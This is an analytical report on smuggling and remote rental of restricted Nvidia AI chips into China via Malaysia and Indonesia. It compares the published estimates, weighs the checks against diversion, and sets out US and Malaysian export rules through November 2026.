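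Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI compared the three estimates:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
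| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The central estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are fairly close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because all three depend partly on one newspaper's count of about 70 sellers. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS result, and Epoch AI reused the CNAS range for the number of dealers in 2024.

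Epoch AI's list of cases also contains less evidence about 2024 than its total of 157,000 chips suggests. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 130,000 of these chips, and much of the hardware in those two cases dates from 2025. The other ten cases add up to about 28,600 chips. More than half of these come from the Singapore fraud charges, and the authorities have not said where those servers ended up. Epoch AI estimated Aperia's share at about 10,000 chips from the value of the transactions. If the 917 servers in the later charges are the same goods, the number is closer to 7,300.

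### Shipments that C4ADS could document

C4ADS counted only shipments it could find in documents. In September 2026, it reported 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one AI server.

The researchers searched Southeast Asian trade data and counted the chips that the records explicitly mentioned. Such records can sometimes link two stages of a shipment's route. In an earlier investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. Trade records indicated that the company had also exported similar hardware.

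C4ADS also searched Chinese government records for buyers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, usually as a small part of a larger contract. These purchases are evidence that chips reached users in China, but the records do not establish which countries the chips passed through.

C4ADS said its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named and covered only six months of government records for the purchases, though not for the 50 shipments. It also argued that finding any cases in public records suggests there are many more, which is plausible but doesn't show how many.

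The $13.4 million is a combined total for three transit countries, so Malaysia's share is unclear. A smaller count by All Eyes on Wagner covered six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. Two of them left Malaysia for China by air in February and March 2025. The exporter was a logistics company that probably handled the goods for someone else, and the investigators could not identify the supplier.

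One of the two Malaysian consignments was described as "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100." No such product exists, since GeForce is Nvidia's line of gaming cards and the H100 is a data center chip. The exporter may have been disguising H100s, or someone may have mislabeled a gaming card, so even a record that names a restricted chip does not prove that the consignment contained one.

### Between millions and billions

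At the prices of the servers that Malaysian customs seized in 2026, 140,000 chips would be worth about $3 billion to $7 billion. That one-year figure is several hundred times the C4ADS total for three years.

False descriptions explain part of the difference. Some Chinese dealers told reporters that they relabeled shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 mislabeled servers worth about $13 million, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). That is nearly as much as all 50 shipments in the C4ADS count. A search for Nvidia product names would have missed these servers, so that method cannot put a useful upper limit on smuggling.

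Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. This is better evidence that smuggling could reach billions of dollars, because it does not rely on dealers' accounts of their own sales or on a guess about how much smuggling escapes detection. However, some of the trade behind the gap may have been lawful.

Dealers have reasons to exaggerate, since seeming to have thousands of chips makes them look more reliable to customers. Some advertise goods they don't yet have. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that in October 2026 Runli Tech, a reseller in Foshan, China, advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The company said the servers were in Malaysia and would go through Hong Kong to Russia or elsewhere. Even at the lower of the two seizure prices, the servers would be worth more than everything C4ADS counted.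 But the advertisement doesn't prove that Runli Tech had them, and the company declined to comment. Grunewald and Fist cite a similar claim from a Chinese startup founder, who thought there were more than 100,000 H100s in China in 2024.

Double counting can also make the estimates too high. If one dealer sells 500 chips to another, who sells them to a university, the two dealers' sales add up to 1,000 chips. Most of the dealers in the news reports said they worked with several distributors, so such sales are probably common. Epoch AI avoided adding its diversion and resale totals together, but its resale total can still include repeated sales of the same chips among dealers.

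A total in the tens of thousands for 2024 seems well supported, given the known cases and how easily smuggling can escape notice. A total above 100,000 is plausible, but only if most of the trade went undetected. Little direct evidence supports the upper ends of the ranges, 440,000 and 772,000 chips.

### Malaysia, Indonesia and rented chips

The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI totals cover all routes into China, and only Juniewicz's comparison isolates Malaysia. If smuggled AI servers made up the entire $3.2 billion gap, they would contain 63,000 to 142,000 chips, or 14% to 30% of Epoch AI's central estimate for the same two years.

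The cases in Epoch AI's list with a reported Malaysian connection involve about 70,000 chips, of which Megaspeed accounts for 50,000. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips Bloomberg counted as imports and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia had cataloged at Megaspeed's sites. In Epoch AI's model, the number of these 50,000 chips that went to China ranges from zero to all of them. The other 20,000 or so include all the chips in the Singapore cases and some that ALX Solutions may have sent only through Singapore.

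The Malaysian list also includes an appliance manufacturer's order for 2,400 H100s, placed through a Malaysian broker. According to Grunewald and Fist's summary of Liu's reporting, the chips spent some weeks in a Malaysian data center and then went to the buyer in China. None of the court cases over Malaysian shipments describes chips leaving a data center for China. The account rests on interviews and procurement documents and has not led to a publicly known prosecution.

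There is no comparable estimate for Indonesia. People in the trade told the Financial Times that dealers in Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan often sent Nvidia chips and Supermicro servers to Shenzhen through Hong Kong, but gave no quantities.

These estimates also leave out remote access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes it in a broader total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to China, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of that total comes from domestic companies' own computing power and rented chips. Smuggling and lawful purchases abroad contribute less.

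*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that remote access alone gives China between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud providers do not publish how much Chinese customers use. Even the low end is slightly above Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. The figures are global and based on the capacity of large American cloud companies, so they are little help in estimating rentals in Johor or Jakarta in 2024.

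### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia has long disputed that smuggling is widespread. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to CyberScoop. The company has also said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit." It argues that large-scale smuggling makes little commercial or technical sense because data centers need service and support that Nvidia provides only for authorized products.

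Evidence now contradicts Huang's statement. According to Epoch AI, a plea deal in a case involving the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Supermicro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege that an intermediary company received about $2.5 billion of servers, and that most of those it ordered at the defendants' direction went on to China. The only specific amount they say reached China is $510 million, in April and May 2025. The allegations remain unproven, and the reported route runs through Thailand.

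The commercial argument is flawed because Nvidia and smugglers have different interests. Nvidia risks stricter export rules if its chips turn up in China, while a dealer can make a large profit on a single order. Epoch AI lists one dealer who sold hardware worth about $50 million for $103 million, and another who sold $180 million of hardware for $230 million. Nvidia could also unintentionally lose track of trade on this scale, since even at the higher server price, 140,000 chips would be worth only about 5% of its revenue for fiscal 2025.

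A lack of official support is a disadvantage, especially for a large cluster, where one failing server can interrupt a job. But Chinese companies already knew how to run Nvidia hardware. They lawfully bought A800s and H800s until late 2023, and in 2024 Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s, a less powerful chip made for China, according to a Reuters report that Grunewald and Fist cite. Engineers who maintain those machines can do much of the same work on smuggled H100s.

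The objection is more convincing for the largest clusters. The biggest order in Epoch AI's list of resale cases is 4,800 chips, less than a third of the number Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. A buyer would have to combine several such orders, without Nvidia's help, to build a comparable system. Renting a complete cluster in Malaysia avoided that problem and was generally lawful in 2024, so the companies that needed the most computing power had good reason to prefer it.

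## Inspections, permits and the limits of knowing who uses a chip

No public record links an AI chip in Malaysia or Indonesia to the company that uses it. Non-public records come closer, but each contains only part of the information needed. A server maker keeps serial numbers, a customs service records a class of goods and a value, a landlord's lease lists a number of megawatts, and a rental company's accounts list customers and hours of use. An investigator would have to match all four to show that a particular company in Hangzhou used a particular H100. In 2023 and 2024, no government routinely collected all four kinds of record.

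License applications would have filled much of this gap, because exporters must tell BIS who will receive the goods, who will use them and for what. Exporters didn't need a license to sell to most buyers in Malaysia and Indonesia, so they generally didn't apply for one. Exporters in the United States also file shipping declarations that name the recipient, but these are confidential under US law and aren't required for servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

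### What each check can detect

Without licenses, sellers and officials had to rely on other checks. The table also includes location verification, a newer technique for confirming roughly where a chip is.

| Check | Physical diversion | Purchase through a front company | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's declaration | Nothing at the time, though prosecutors can later charge a false statement | Little, because the front company may really hold the servers | Nothing, unless the form asks about customers |
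| Seller's screening | Warning signs before the sale | Registered Chinese owners, but not hidden control | Usually nothing |
| Server maker's audit | Missing servers, if auditors match serial numbers | Little | Little |
| End-use check by BIS | Missing servers on the day of the visit | Some signs, from documents and interviews | Some signs, if the operator shows its customer contracts |
| Landlord's knowledge | Servers leaving, or a fall in power use | The tenant's name and who pays the rent | Usually nothing |
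| Location verification | Chips that answer from far away or stop answering | Nothing | Nothing |

A dishonest buyer faces no penalty for a false declaration on the day of the sale, but prosecutors can use it later. In the Singapore fraud case, they could bring charges over statements to Dell and Supermicro without establishing where the servers ended up. For servers that stay in Johor, the declaration may even be accurate, because a rental company can promise to operate the machines itself and keep that promise while a Chinese customer uses all of them.

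Sellers compare buyers' names with the Entity List and with company registers. In May 2025 BIS also published a list of warning signs for sellers, including a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling for the chips it is ordering. This test is sensible, but each seller sees only its own orders. A buyer with room for 10,000 chips could order 10,000 from each of three suppliers without looking suspicious to any of them.

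### Audits by server makers

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia had asked Dell and Supermicro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. The Commerce Department had been asking Nvidia how its chips had reached China. According to the same report, some buyers had already passed Supermicro's inspections by putting copied serial numbers on other machines.

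This kind of audit mainly tests whether servers have been physically diverted. A front company that keeps its servers passes, and so does a company that rents its servers to Chinese customers. The server maker is also auditing its own customers, whose orders it wants to keep.

The hard-drive case suggests how the market adapted to the stricter checks of late 2024. The name on the contract changed, but the Chinese developer kept using the servers.

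### End-use checks

BIS can visit a buyer before it approves a license or after the goods arrive. Most sales to Malaysia and Indonesia involved no license application, so BIS could visit those buyers only after delivery. It completed more than 1,500 checks worldwide in fiscal 2023, covering every kind of controlled goods, but had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. An officer also needs the host government's cooperation and has to choose which of hundreds of importers to visit.

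Inspectors are more likely to discover that servers are missing if they choose which ones to check from the maker's list of serial numbers rather than from the racks. If a buyer has received 1,000 servers and sent 50 of them to China, an inspector who picks 50 serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those machines has a better than 90% chance of asking for at least one that is gone. A sample taken from the racks can't include any of the missing servers.

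Even a site visit, the better method, shows only that the servers were there that day. They can be moved a week later, so one visit is not enough, particularly where equipment is still in boxes, as it reportedly was at Megaspeed's site in Johor.

For the other two routes, an inspector needs bank records, directors' emails or customer contracts. An inspector visiting a data center has no general right to see them, and in 2024 a rental company with a Chinese tenant had usually broken no rule that would justify asking for them.

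Malaysia also makes its own verification visits to data centers, although these cannot establish where every server has been. Its trade ministry said that visits to data centers occupied by Speedmatrix were part of regular monitoring, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

### What landlords know

A data center landlord knows more about day-to-day operations than anyone except the tenant. Its guards see equipment arrive and leave, and it could see on its meters that power use had dropped by about a megawatt if a tenant took out a hundred H100 servers. But tenants also replace machines or switch them off for ordinary reasons, and a landlord has little incentive to question a customer who pays on time. It also sees nothing when servers go from the airport to a warehouse and on to China, as in most of the alleged smuggling.

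The tenant named on a data center lease is often not the company using the chips. According to Tan, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. If YTL's contract was with Speedmatrix, YTL's tenant list would not have included Alibaba.

In November 2026 Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise all data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that the US had just put on the Entity List. An operator can easily screen for those companies by name, but it would need a more thorough check to identify a new company with the same people behind it.

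### Location verification

Location verification uses a signal's travel time to set a limit on how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. If the server is in Singapore, an answer that fast rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away at its nearest point.

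The test gives only a chip's maximum distance from the server. Jakarta is about 900 kilometers from Singapore, so the same response time could come from a chip there or in Johor, and the company would need more servers in other cities to tell them apart. Congested networks also cause delays, so a slow response doesn't prove that a chip is far away. A chip in storage, as many of Megaspeed's may have been, doesn't respond at all, so the lack of a response is a reason to visit but doesn't prove smuggling. The method also assumes that nobody can extract the chip's key and use it to respond from another machine.

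A location check would have caught none of the rentals described in the press. INF Tech worked from Shanghai, but the chips it rented were in Jakarta, so a check would have confirmed that they were where Indosat said they were.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built such software, first for its Blackwell chips. Customers can choose whether to install it, so it can help honest data centers prove their chips are in place but is much less useful against smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exported chips. BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule contains no such requirement. Chinese regulators have objected to the idea, and in July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors.

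### Malaysia's permit requirement

In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia had few ways to do this because exporters did not yet need permits for AI chips.

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit under the Strategic Trade Act to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The Sun reported that the ministry said this would close gaps while it was considering adding the chips to its main control list.

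The legal basis is narrower than the announcement. The ministry used Section 12 of the act, a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods, which requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods could be used in a restricted activity. The directive was meant to restrict chips that may be used in activities relating to weapons of mass destruction, according to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). An exporter selling servers to a Chinese shopping site could argue that it suspects no such use. The ministry's statement that all exports need a permit leaves less room for that argument, but a court might have to decide which reading is right.

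Baker McKenzie described the directive as a response to concern that companies were using Malaysia to get around US controls. The directive addresses only one way of doing this. It requires a permit when a chip leaves Malaysia or passes through it, but not for a sale between Malaysian companies or the rental of a server to a user in China.

There do not seem to be public figures on how many exporters have applied for permits or how many the ministry has refused. Even good figures would mainly cover exporters who follow the rules, not mislabeled cargo like the servers that customs seized in June 2026. For honest trade, however, the permit gives Malaysia a record of an export before it happens, which it did not have in 2024. The ministry has also proposed making end-use statements mandatory in permit applications, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*.

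### Indonesia's controls

In 2023 and 2024, Indonesia had no general law on strategic exports comparable to Malaysia's. It regulated nuclear materials and chemicals separately, and its trade law allowed the government to restrict exports in the national interest. An Indonesian company that bought H100s therefore dealt mainly with ordinary customs declarations at home and with American rules on any onward shipment. Indonesia and the United States promised to cooperate on export controls in a joint statement on trade in July 2025, but such a promise does not require customs officers to look for AI servers.

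The lack of a domestic permit mattered less in the INF case because the racks reportedly stayed in Jakarta. A directive like Malaysia's would not have applied to that contract.

### US action on remote access before November 2026

Export lawyers had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. BIS took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

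In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large AI models. It had not finalized the proposal by the end of the year. The proposal would usually not have covered a locally owned rental company in Johor unless that company resold an American company's service. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to extend export controls to remote access, but it did not become law that year.

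BIS also began offering approved status to foreign data centers in the fall of 2024. Operators could receive chips without separate licenses if they disclosed information about their customers and accepted reviews. The program mattered mainly in countries where chips needed a license, such as those in the Gulf. Operators in Malaysia could already buy the same chips without a license and without giving BIS any information.

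In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a license might be necessary if a seller knew a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese military or weapons purposes. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January BIS rule that eased the review of some chip exports to China, contained the first broad requirement to name remote users. Applicants had to list those located or headquartered in China and seven other countries and territories. But the requirement applied only to applications under that policy, so it did not reveal who was renting chips already in Johor.

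### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added two license requirements that would have covered much of the trade of 2023 and 2024. One depends on the country the chips go to and the other on who uses the data center.

A license is now required to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them from one party to another within one of those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. In 2024, a locally owned Malaysian company could buy an H100 server without a license. Its supplier now needs one, even if all the company's customers are Malaysian.

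Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement if the necessary reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports by the American companies, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) places the duty on the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. Under the second reading, a separate server maker that sells to an American cloud company would have to report.

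The second requirement applies worldwide. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. This includes computing power provided through an intermediary. American cloud companies have no general exemption. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it adopted in 2023 for sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad.

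The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure BIS introduced in 2023. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. They would fill 95 servers and draw about one megawatt. They would take more than four and a half years to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but they could train smaller models or run finished ones.

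INF Tech's racks in Jakarta exceed the threshold roughly sevenfold. The unnamed developer's 300 servers in Malaysia may also exceed it, but the reporters did not identify their chips. The cluster was about three times the threshold if it used H100s, but just below it if it used A100s, since 2,400 of those total 11.98 million points.

The limit applies to one data center or to several linked by a network so that they share work as a single system. The control also covers later changes. For example, a Malaysian operator that buys chips for local customers needs a license once it starts renting a large share of them to a Chinese company. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions."

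Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees, are exempt. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. The exemption also makes use hard to verify, because the same accelerators can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another. BIS could not tell the two apart from a server count or an electricity bill. It would need records of the jobs, or would have to trust the operator's description.

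The rule closes much of the loophole for remote access, but it does not cover rentals below the threshold or recommender systems. However, McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described the rule as closing the loophole.

### Evidence of diversion and checks on ownership

BIS says it chose the five countries because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." A finding of risk is enough to justify a license requirement, but it does not show how many chips left Malaysia or Indonesia. The inclusion of Singapore, where few of the chips stay, suggests that BIS was considering billing and trading companies as well as data centers. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face consequences such as import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

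Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, checking for direct or indirect ownership, or control, by people in China or the other listed countries. Checking for control goes beyond the older headquarters rule and comes closer to addressing the difficulty in cases like Megaspeed's. But sellers still cannot demand a customer's bank records, so they may not discover hidden control.

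The rule could also affect how people judge the rentals of 2023 and 2024. According to Morrison Foerster, it contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data center projects with Chinese remote users. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the existing control as covering chips exported "for" entities headquartered in China. Read broadly, "for" might include a cluster that a local company bought for a single Chinese tenant. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 are a strong argument against treating ordinary rentals as past violations. There would also have been little need for a new license requirement if those rentals had already been unlawful. The legality of a cluster bought for a particular customer, such as INF's, is more open to dispute.

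### Reactions in Southeast Asia

Malaysia had begun to respond before the rule appeared. On November 12 its trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). If such a law requires operators to disclose their customers, it could give the government records that an export permit does not.

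After the announcement the minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. Fifty-five of them were operating that month, according to Tan. Johari also wanted Washington to clarify how the licenses would work for data centers that serve third parties. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules, and asked accusers to produce shipping manifests, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Asking for manifests is fair when the accusation is smuggling, but they can't show remote access, because the chips stay where they are.

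Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on December 1 that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips American companies make there go only to the United States, but would not accept terms that kept Chinese companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He was describing trade negotiations over chip production, and BIS's summary of its rule contains neither condition. His remarks don't show how far Malaysia will help enforce the control on data centers, but they suggest that it won't turn away Chinese tenants solely because they are Chinese.

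Companies in Malaysia need clearer guidance on the licenses, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI are now at risk, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers across the region, with Malaysia especially exposed, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). If he is right, the size of the drop will be some evidence of how much of that demand was Chinese.

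### Records that did not exist in 2023 and 2024

Applications under the country license will name the buyer, the end user and the intended use for most new chips going to Malaysia and Indonesia. Reports under the exception for American companies should cover much of the rest. BIS will be able to compare these documents with customs records and with what its officers find on visits, which it could not do for the servers that arrived in Johor in 2024.

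The data center control should produce a list of operators that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The applications due by February 17 may also cover contracts from 2024, since some are probably still running. BIS would learn from an application who the customer is now, but not necessarily who used the same servers two years ago.

Sellers and operators will also have to investigate who owns their customers and keep records of what they find, which prosecutors can demand later. In 2024, a seller that had never asked about ownership could say it had no reason to know that a customer had a Chinese parent company. That defense will be harder to make once the rule requires sellers to ask.

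US law generally keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders will still depend on court cases, congressional inquiries and leaks. The applications describe what a customer intends to do with the chips, and BIS will still have to find out what the customer did with them. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so BIS may yet change the threshold and the reporting terms.
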